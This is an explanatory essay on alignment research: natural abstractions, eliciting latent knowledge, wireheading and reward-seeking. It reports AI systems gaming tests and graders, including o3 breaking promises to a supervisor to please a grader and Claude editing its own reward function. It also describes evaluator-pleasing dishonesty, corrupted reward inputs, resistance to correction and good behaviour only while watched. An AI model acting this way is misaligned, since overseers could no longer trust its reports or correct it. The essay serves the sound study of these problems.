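Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ always satisfy some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given that shared value. But recovering a human concept from an AI's model requires only that the AI's latents are a mediator and that the human concept is redundant.

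Contentment does badly on redundancy if smiles are the only evidence. In the care-home owner's earlier figures, 70% of residents smile, and seeing a resident's face reduces her uncertainty about whether he is content from 0.89 bits to 0.54 bits on average. If X₁ is his face at breakfast and X₂ is his face at supper, the theorem limits the uncertainty that remains, given the AI's latents, to 2 × 0.54, or about 1.09 bits. This is more than the 0.89 bits she started with, so the bound is useless. Using a month of breakfasts for X₁ and a month of suppers for X₂ would improve the bound if each smile were new evidence, but it would help much less with a resident who smiles all month out of politeness.

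The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also hard to satisfy. The owner and the AI may agree about faces and sleep in an ordinary month. But under the plan that pays staff for smiles, the AI might predict that many residents will smile on camera and cry at night, while the owner expects few to do so. The theorem then no longer applies to those observations, though it could still apply to others on which the two agree. An AI that predicts better than people do will often disagree with them in this way when it considers unusual plans.

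Wentworth and Lorell hoped to extend the result. An earlier version of the paper used looser "stochastic" natural latents, which keep some randomness even given the observations and have weaker guarantees. They later announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of the kind described above also exists. They withdrew the proof in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* because it had a fatal flaw, and called the problem open. Wentworth's research update *The Plan* (2025) describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on natural abstraction so far, with the next yet to be found.

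### Goodness, loyalty and honesty

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes the examples in this literature. Wentworth and Lorell mostly use gases and dogs, with occasional teacups and biased coins, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, even though much of the interest in the theory comes from hopes about human values. The essay proposes a set of test concepts ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but leaves constructing latents for them to later posts.

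Readers added harder cases. One pointed out that chairs vary enormously in shape and are united by their use as a seat for one person, which is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or gases. Another proposed honesty and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest. A third said that a soldier who lays an ambush is deceptive but hardly dishonest, while one who lures the enemy with a white flag is both.

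One commenter's explanation is that the meaning of "honesty", like that of "pest" and "flourishing", includes a value judgment. We hesitate to call the ambush dishonest partly because we don't condemn it. If that is right, two observers could agree on every physical detail of the ambush and still classify it differently because they approve of different things, and more footage would not resolve their disagreement.

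A defender of natural latents could look for redundancy among people instead. Laws are human inventions, but police, courts and citizens mostly agree on what the law is, so an observer can learn it from any large enough group of them. "Honest" may work the same way within a community. But the observer learns only which acts these people call honest. Like the anthropologist, an AI could represent that perfectly and still decide how to behave by some other standard.

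In a comment on an early overview of the hypothesis, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85% that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions and that the general hypothesis holds. He was less certain that human values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because values can differ widely between distant cultures. Two residents may mean the same thing by "solitude" even if one loves it and the other dreads it. In the notation of the pointers problem, an AI might share the variables X and still need to learn the utility function u.

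### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses the same question with a richer structure. Demski's 2025 review, *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total text fetched. Information relevant to several questions should go in one notebook with several tags, because otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch it twice.

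*Elementary Condensation*, an essay from April 2026, gives a small example. A coin flip selects animals or tools as the topic, and each of three words is then one of two possibilities, such as "cat" or "dog" for animals. Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, one of which records the topic. Answering a question about two words therefore requires reading four bits, although the words contain only three bits of information between them, because the topic is read twice. Storing the topic once in a shared record reduces the total to three.

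Eisenstat proved that any two filing systems that score well enough contain approximately the same concepts. A natural latent is the special case in which a single variable holds everything the observables share. Condensation allows layers, so a model of the care home could have one latent for the whole building, another for a corridor and another for a married couple. This seems to fit human concepts better, since few of them apply to everything at once.

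Demski notes that a near-perfect filing system does not always exist, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. Like natural latents, the theory assumes that the agents share some variables at the start. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski explains that the agents need to agree only that these variables exist, and can disagree about them in other ways. Demski's review suggests thinking of these variables as the questions an agent wants to answer. An AI with different questions could then arrive at different concepts, and the problem with honesty would return.

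*Elementary Condensation* also describes a first attempt to compute these scores for real networks, comparing ways of breaking a small language model's internal activity into features. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, reached 86% of the best possible score. It also scored higher than the alternatives on the openings of 50,000 children's stories. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, scored highest on a task where the shared concept was which of fifty words had come first, and where each of the autoencoder's features represented a single word. The experiments did not test Eisenstat's theorem, which would have required checking whether two high-scoring sets of features agreed. Squires (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treats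 extracting concepts from networks as identifying the process that generated the data, and gives a general theorem about when this is possible.

### Whether networks converge, and on what

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Under this hypothesis, they converge because they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including convergence with the human brain, but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that uses only neural recordings to recover a representation space shared by different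 people's brains.

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. A network turns each input into a point in a space of many dimensions, and researchers compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher by chance. Wide networks have more dimensions, which inflates many measures, and deep ones have more layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of inputs between two networks and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairings produced. Most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. Networks still matched in which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not in how near those neighbours were.

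In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the global measures also depended on distances and the neighbour measure did not. To build a global measure that doesn't compare distances, they found the shortest set of links joining all the points in each network and counted how many links two networks shared. More capable networks shared more of these links too, but the trend faded when the lengths also had to match. At the loosest setting, a link 10% longer in one network than in the other still counts for 0.91, but at the middle setting it counts for less than 0.0001.

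The networks therefore match more closely on which inputs resemble each other than on how much they do. This is encouraging for finding a familiar concept inside an AI, but less so for having the AI optimize for that concept, since small differences of degree can change which plan ranks highest. These studies also compare whole arrangements of inputs and do not test whether any particular variable satisfies mediation or redundancy.

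*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. In language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. But Gröger and colleagues found this global measure, among others, to be inflated, so the comparison does little to explain away the agreement about neighbours.

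The argument from shared data is stronger. People choose what to photograph and write about, and cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. An image network and a language network may both have a concept of cars because people photograph cars and write about them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) disputes the inference from convergence to a single underlying reality, and argues that a stronger account is needed of what fixes the content of a representation. If an internal state responds to both contented and polite residents, agreement between two networks would not show whether it represents contentment or politeness, because both networks could have learned the same confusion.

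Whether a concept comes from nature or from human records may not matter much for pointing an AI at values, as long as the AI has the concept. An AI trained on human writing has reason to learn human categories either way. The source matters more for systems that learn mainly from simulations, scientific instruments or their own trial and error, which would have less human-made material to learn from. Current networks are weak evidence about such systems because so many of them have learned from similar photographs and text. A better test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would use networks trained on data that people neither wrote nor selected.

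## Why feedback can teach an AI to satisfy the evaluator instead

An AI may share the concept of contentment with the people it serves and still not aim at it. Developers usually try to point a system at the right concept through feedback. People or programs score what the system does, and training changes the system to raise the scores. But every score comes from some process, such as a manager filling in a checklist or a program reading survey forms. Feedback meant to point the system at the residents' contentment may therefore fit the aim of getting a good verdict from whoever or whatever gives the scores just as well.

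### Judging the future by today's standard

Dewey contrasted an agent that seeks a high output from its scoring program with one that judges possible futures using its current program. This contrast covers the simplest case, in which somebody has an accurate program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved theorems about a similar contrast for agents that can rewrite their own goals.

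In their model, a utility function gives each moment a score between 0 and 1, later moments count for less, and the agent can replace its utility function as part of any action. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the function it will have at that moment, while a "realistic" agent scores the whole future with its current function and accounts for how replacing that function would change its later behaviour.

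Suppose the care-home AI counts each month 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady monthly score of s then adds up to s × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10s. Good care scores 0.8 a month. If the AI swaps its scoring program for one that always returns 1, it will neglect care, and the original program would score each resulting month 0.2.

| | Keep the program | Swap the program |
|---|---|---|
| Total by the program the AI will have | 8 | 10 |
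| Total by the program the AI has now | 8 | 2 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for any hedonistic agent. They also prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will change itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. An agent that ignores how changes to itself affect its later behaviour is indifferent to those changes and may damage itself by accident.

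Because the realistic agent is stable, it will resist the designers' corrections if they got the original function wrong. It also has a reason to stop learning if they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value.

The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the agent's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program. A realistic agent won't type a command that sets its own utility to 1, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Demski suggests having the utility function score the agent's model of the world instead of the reports the agent receives, so that an agent that knows the wins are false gives them no credit. This works only to the extent that the agent's model is accurate.

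### When the standard is in a person

Dewey's design solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem is that the standard for judging the AI is in people's minds, and the AI can change that standard by changing the people, as Demski and Garrabrant's drug example illustrates.

Demski doubts that Dewey's value learners avoid the problem of learning to satisfy the evaluator, because it isn't obvious how to set up their uncertainty about the utility function. If what a person says next year determines what will count as good for her then, the AI gains by changing what she says.

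Several proposals try to remove this incentive. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as information about an unknown utility function. A constraint based on the agent's own beliefs limits what it may do. An AI could also serve each person only as they are at the moment, but it would then be as inconsistent over time as they are.

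Another idea, which Demski credits to Stuart Armstrong, is for the AI to delete from its model every path by which it could manipulate a person's values, and then plan as if those paths did not exist. Somebody would have to say which paths are manipulative, since ordinary information, such as telling Margaret that the choir meets on Tuesdays, may also change what a person wants. The plans could also stop making sense. Demski imagines Sally and Ben, who are equally easy to influence and hear the same words from the AI in the same room. If the AI treats only Sally as immune, it will plan for them to react differently, although they will react alike. Using imagined ideal judges as the standard instead of real people does not fully solve the problem either, if the AI can influence what those judges would decide.

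### Asking the AI what it knows

A more modest goal is to train an AI to answer questions honestly. The owner who misjudged the bonus scheme because she relied on smiles would have needed only one honest answer about whether the residents were content. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows about events that people cannot see.

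"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond by predicting that somebody will tamper with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere. More cameras would help for a while, but the AI would still search for plans that look good on all of them.

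The developers therefore add a second output, a reporter, that draws on the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also be honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
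- A *human simulator* takes the actions and the forecast video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer.

As long as people judge the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake.

The developers could try to favour the translator by rewarding a feature other than accuracy, such as how hard the answers are to predict from the video. For the same reassuring video, a human simulator always answers "yes", while a translator answers "yes" or "no" depending on what has happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities that a person watching the video would consider. Its answers would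 be hard to predict from the video but would have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

### A formal version of the problem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem using causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. These causal graphs have three kinds of node: chance variables represent facts about the world, decisions represent what the agent does, and utilities represent what training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it decides.

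The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, along with a question Q, and gives an answer D. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. The diagram has arrows from Y to the measurements but none from Y to the utility U, because the developers can't check an answer about sunshine against the actual sunshine.

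A variable is observable to someone who has direct access to it when they make a decision, and latent to everyone else. Neptune was latent to the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. For honest reporting, it matters whether a variable is latent to the developers, because they give the feedback. The AI may have instruments that they lack, or it may learn more from the same readings. For example, a drone's operator can receive the same laser measurements as the drone but be unable to interpret them.

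Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that selects a policy (a way of choosing actions) for each probability distribution the environment might follow. For example, temperature readings might average 10°C in one country and 20°C in another. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every distribution. Suppose the weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind" and that another station's observations will decide its reward. If it is robustly capable, it stops reporting the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is.

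An agent answers honestly when it reports the value it considers most probable given what it observes, and truthfully when it reports the actual value. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when repeating one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train an agent to be honest.

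The reward depends on what the evaluator thinks is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because it gets the most reward by giving the answer the evaluator believes. For example, an evaluator who always mistakes a polite smile for contentment rewards the agent for making the same mistake. Random mistakes do less harm because the agent can't predict them.

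### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem covers the more favourable case, in which all the feedback during training is correct. It has three conditions:

- Training rewards an answer exactly when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions, but does make mistakes under at least one other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

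Under these conditions, the strategy may produce a human simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator does not have to be human.

For the proof, let E be the evaluator's verdict, and compare two utility functions:

U = 1 if D is the most probable value of Y given what the agent observes, and 0 otherwise

Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

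Under every training distribution, the most probable truth is also the most probable verdict, so the same policies maximize U and Ũ. An agent that maximizes Ũ everywhere is therefore also optimal by U during training. It counts as robustly capable there, and an indifferent strategy may output it. Under the distribution where the evaluator goes wrong, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth for at least one question, and this agent gives the most probable verdict.

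The theorem assumes that the AI and the developers share the same variables, so its result does not depend on ontology mismatch. Feedback can therefore fail to teach the intended goal even if every human concept has an exact counterpart in the AI.

### A thousand correct answers

Suppose the care home trains an AI to answer the question "Is this resident in bed?" at night. The night manager marks each answer by checking a pressure mat under the mattress. An honest reporter answers using everything it knows, including doors, lights and footsteps, which we assume is always enough to settle the question. A human simulator gives whatever answer the manager will conclude from the mat.

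The mats work perfectly for the first 1,000 questions, and both reporters answer every one correctly. At 95% confidence, each reporter's error rate on similar questions is therefore below 0.3%.

Then a fault makes every mat read "in bed" all the time. Both reporters can tell, but the manager can't. Over the next 100 questions, the resident is out of bed 12 times, including once on the bathroom floor.

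| | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before the fault, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers after the fault, out of 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Answers the manager marks correct after the fault, out of 100 | 88 | 100 |

If training continues on the manager's marks, it will penalize the honest reporter 12 times for being right.

The owners could not have told from the first 1,000 answers whether they had an honest reporter or a human simulator. Suppose they first thought that training was three times as likely to produce an honest reporter. Both kinds of reporter were certain to give each of those answers, so each answer multiplies the odds by 1, and the odds would still be three to one even after another million questions of the same kind.

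### What the theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. Their theorem shows only that a human simulator may result. It doesn't give a probability, so a method could produce honest agents 999 times in 1,000 and still be consistent with the theorem. The agent's owners could have probabilistic assurance if they had good grounds for the odds they started with, but those grounds would have to come from something other than the feedback.

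One reason is inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating what the predictor already knows would be the most natural way to answer questions. But copying a person's judgment might be easier if the predictor's concepts are very unlike human ones and the translation is long.

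The formal theorem covers only indifferent methods, so it doesn't apply to a method with a reliable bias toward honesty, even one that looks only at behaviour. The summary is broader than the theorem in this respect. But Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. A helpful bias that nobody can demonstrate therefore gives the owners no assurance.

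The phrase "depends only on agent behaviour" does not rule out feedback based on what happens inside the system. Engineers might find the part of the network that represents a resident standing in the corridor, switch it on artificially, and see whether the answer changes. An honest reporter's answer should change, while a human simulator that uses only the mat should keep answering "in bed". Friedl and colleagues suggest using such interpretability methods to provide feedback. The test would have to check that the answer changes in the right direction, because disturbing the predictor's state would also affect the reporter that uses it as a source of random numbers.

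Economists have long studied ways to reward people for revealing what they privately know. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. But this works only if the auctioneer hands over the item, whereas an AI's owners need it to stay honest on questions for which nobody will ever reward it.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

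Turner doubts that trained systems will usually come to want the signal that trained them. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published under the name TurnTrout, he argues that these rewards strengthen the computations that led to them, without necessarily making the system seek reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the button strengthens habits of noticing, grabbing and binning rubbish. If the robot later realizes that it could press the button itself, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave the rubbish on the floor.

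Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain spot, and that spot has the only red object in the room, training favours seeking reward, seeking the spot and seeking red things equally. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care about that above all.

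Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without building an explicit model of the world for planning. One critic replied that such methods can still produce a network that has learned to plan, and that it may use its planning to get reward.

Turner commented that the easy and hard problems in Demski's account of wireheading both rest on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning, and that designers should ask which sequence of rewards would build good values into the AI. Demski agreed that seeking control of reward is not part of the definition of a reinforcement learner. But Demski argued that feedback can't penalize an agent for modelling the feedback process, because an accurate model of that process predicts the feedback at least as well as any equally competent alternative. For example, developers could punish an AI for tampering with its own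 circuits and still leave it free to manipulate people.

Turner replied that timing could solve this. If an AI already cares about making diamonds when it first learns about its training, it may earn its rewards by making them, which leaves little for later training to change. Demski disagreed, with low confidence, arguing that the order in which an AI learns things makes little difference if large networks contain something like all the candidate hypotheses from the start. Demski thought this was more plausible for language models than for reinforcement learning. Turner answered that the AI could set its own learning rate to zero, so that no later feedback would change it.

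These positions conflict less than they seem to. Demski is concerned with what feedback can rule out, and the impossibility theorem supports the claim that correct feedback alone can't rule out the human simulator. The theorem doesn't address Turner's concern, which is what training will produce.

The 2022 essay assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. In a follow-up essay, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, partly because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and partly because that text describes clever AIs as chasing reward, a stereotype the models may apply to themselves. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not make a system reliably prefer getting reward without finishing a task over finishing it without reward.

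### What trained models pursue

Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead its model Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models much more often find unintended ways to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. Turner calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from wanting reward for its own sake.

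A model can seek a grader's approval without tampering with the reward function, so the rarity of tampering does not show what a model is aiming for. Its stated reasoning may not show this either because, as Turner notes, a model that writes about getting a higher reward may only mean doing well.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believe about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

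The models came from two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, because the leadership preferred honesty whenever the grader rewarded completion. The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so the large difference came from its new belief that the grader rewards honesty.

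The same tendency appeared in minor points of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the conflict did not involve the grader, their behaviour changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

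Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than prompts because models can recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Reading the models' reasoning also misses some cases of reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to reveal it, the two o3 models discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without discussing the grader.

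These results are more relevant to the human simulator than to Turner's reward optimizer. When the grader and the developers wanted different things, the late model mostly did what it thought the grader wanted. The results don't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task and did not tamper with any reward signal. The measure also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, but in either case the grader's wishes are the wrong target for a pointer set by feedback.

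Changing a model's beliefs about the grader can expose this difference, but it doesn't show how to train it out. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for a misdeed may only change its beliefs about what graders reward in that setting. A model that had become more honest could then pass the same tests as one that had only learned more about its grader.

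## Using the concept of human values a model has already learned

Feedback must both define a system's target and make the system pursue it. Another approach separates these tasks. People's values shape what they write and do, so a system that predicts human text or behaviour well should already represent much of what people value. Designers would then only need to find that part of the system's model and attach its motivation to it. Wentworth has made two proposals for doing this, and Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that learns the way the brain does, has made a third.

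### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asks whether ordinary training might produce an AI that pursues human values without special effort. He first imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values, just as their bodies do. But nobody could use those values as a target without knowing which patterns of molecules make them up. Wentworth calls this information the embedding, and says that pointing to human values means specifying it.

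The simulation would contain trees in the same hidden way, yet many neural networks have a single neuron, or a simple direction in their internal activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of predictive system would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He later said the figure was about the inputs to human values, and designers would also need the AI to represent how much people value each input.

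A second round of training attaches the concept to a new system, which learns from human ratings and can draw on the first network. The ratings are only a proxy for what is good, but if the first network's concept of human values predicts them well, using that concept may be the easiest way to score well. For this to work, the ratings must be accurate enough to lead the system to the concept, but noisy enough that it can't work out how the raters decide. Wentworth warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions, and that most of the objectives developers use would fail to. By trial and error, developers might find an objective that works, but this process also favours systems that only appear to work.

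Wentworth gave this path a 10–20% chance of working if the simple embedding exists. Multiplying that by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%. His overall estimate in 2020 was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. The proposal has no separate way to handle changes in the concept as the AI learns. It relies on the first aligned AI to develop better methods for its successors, although nobody could be sure that this AI was aligned.

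### When raters make predictable mistakes

The main objection to this proposal is that raters make systematic mistakes. Suppose the care-home manager rates plans as good or bad and gets 5% of them wrong, always because she mistakes polite smiles for contentment. The system could explain her ratings by "what is good for residents" and treat the 5% as noise. Or it could explain them by "what the manager approves of", which predicts every rating.

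Suppose the system starts out favouring the first explanation by a million to one, because it has already learned that concept, and then adjusts the odds by how well each explanation predicts the ratings. Each mistaken rating counts against the first explanation by a factor of 20, and its lead is gone after about 70 ratings in total.

Random noise helps, as Wentworth hoped. If one rating in five also flips at random, the lead lasts for about 355 ratings. But more data will eventually erase the lead as long as the manager's mistakes remain predictable. Training a neural network to match the ratings pushes it in the same direction, though it doesn't literally calculate odds like these.

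Readers of Wentworth's essay pointed out other concepts that could be mistaken for human values. A good predictor would also have concepts of what various groups *say* about values, and the more of these it has, the more likely one of them is to fit the ratings best. Human values might also correlate in the training data with the curve of people's lips or the money in their bank accounts. A neuron that appears to represent human values might respond to one of these instead, and strong optimization would then break the correlation.

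Wentworth argued that if many predictive systems learn a basically correct concept, an AI is less likely to pursue a rough approximation of it. One reader replied that a correct concept in the AI's world model could still affect its motivation in the wrong way. An AI with some other goal could use its accurate knowledge of developers' wishes to behave well while they are watching.

### Redirecting a learned search

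Wentworth's later essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* removes the raters from the process. It assumes that the AI has concepts people can recognize, and that it contains a general-purpose search, a process that takes in a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Engineers with very good interpretability tools would find the search and the concept they want it to target, then write that concept into the place where the search keeps its goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search.

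If the method worked, it would solve inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt the goal its designers chose. It would not solve outer alignment, which means choosing a good goal. Wentworth expects that engineers would have to compose the target in the AI's internal language, and guesses that "user intention" is easier to express there than "human values". They would probably have to retarget the AI's search regularly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. If the AI's picture of the world later changed a great deal, the target might no longer represent what they intended. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

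One critic doubted that capable systems would contain such a search, because search is slower than rules of thumb. However many plans a system compared, much would depend on which plans it considered. Suppose the care-home AI has learned to think of rotas that impress inspectors. If engineers redirect only its final choice toward contentment, it will pick whichever of those rotas produces the most contentment. Another critic gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would be useless if the goal became to have as many pawns as possible.

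Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. He also said that people can take on quite arbitrary tasks. One acquaintance's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. A search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and Wentworth added that engineers would need to redirect only the outermost call. The first critic accepted this as a plausible design but still expected real systems to rely more on specialized habits.

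Retargeting the search was the last technical step of *The Plan* in 2023, and the update at the end of 2025 still included it. A commenter on the update objected that concepts such as love and humour may not be natural for an AI, because they may depend on how human minds are built, as may the way people's values develop when they reflect. Engineers would then need an indirect target such as CEV, which the commenter doubts an AI would learn as a simple concept. Someone replying to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* likewise expects some match between AI and human concepts, but only for the purely predictive aspects of the natural world. Language models are a partial exception, because they have to predict what people write about love and humour.

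### Making "human flourishing" motivating

In 2023 Byrnes proposed a plan for model-based reinforcement learning agents. These have a world model, which produces thoughts, and a learned value function, which scores how appealing each thought is. Byrnes thinks the brain works roughly like this. If someone you greatly admired told you the moon was wonderful, your brain might attach a positive value to the concept of the moon. You would then enjoy moon posters, want to go there, and object to plans to blow it up.

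As a simplification, the value of a thought is a weighted average over the concepts in it:

value of a thought = Σ (weight of each concept × value of that concept).

The designers would let the AI learn until it had the concept "human flourishing", which it needs to understand people who use the phrase. They would then find the corresponding internal activity and edit the value function to assign it a very high value, perhaps setting everything else to zero. If flourishing is set to 100, the thought of recharging the battery scores 0 on its own, but "Recharge, so that I can look after the residents tonight" might give flourishing a quarter of the weight and score 25, so the AI recharges. Real agents can't reason out every step like this, so the AI would also have to attach some value to useful habits. It might then come to care about those habits for their own sake.

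To locate the concept, the designers could play videos to the AI and record its activity whenever a character says "human flourishing". But this might pick out the concept of someone *saying* the words rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes would have the designers check when the activity occurs and what it connects to. He avoided the target "I am being helpful" because they would have to identify when the AI is being sincerely helpful, which its actions can't show. He also avoided CEV because he has no idea what a world that fulfilled it would look like, so he doubts that an AI could recognize one.

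This AI would have no reason to persuade itself that flourishing means hydrogen, because it would judge doing so by its current values, as Dewey's agent does. The danger comes from ordinary learning. As the AI discovers new options, the many associations that make up "human flourishing" may start to conflict. For example, it might have to decide whether people who had heavily modified their bodies and minds still counted, and the plan gives designers no control over what it decides.

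By the end of 2025, Byrnes had written in *My AGI safety research* that the plan had "severe issues" that might have no solution. His main worry was that it clashes with continuous learning and with extending concepts to new situations. He thought the same of his other idea, giving an AI something like human social instincts through its reward function. But in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he listed how narrow the target is among his three reasons for being less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. The 2023 plan aims only for a future much better than the present, not the best possible one, so its concept of flourishing could be somewhat off.

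### What Barnett claimed in 2023

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had shown one part of alignment to be easier than Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. He warned that his argument was easy to misread. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected AIs to be unable to understand human values, or that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, cared about them.

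Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad. An AI could understand values without giving anyone such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, however, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant. Barnett predicted that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function about as good as human judgment. In the care home, a planning program could describe the month each plan would lead to, and a language model could score the description. Barnett granted that getting an AI to care about such scores was a separate problem.

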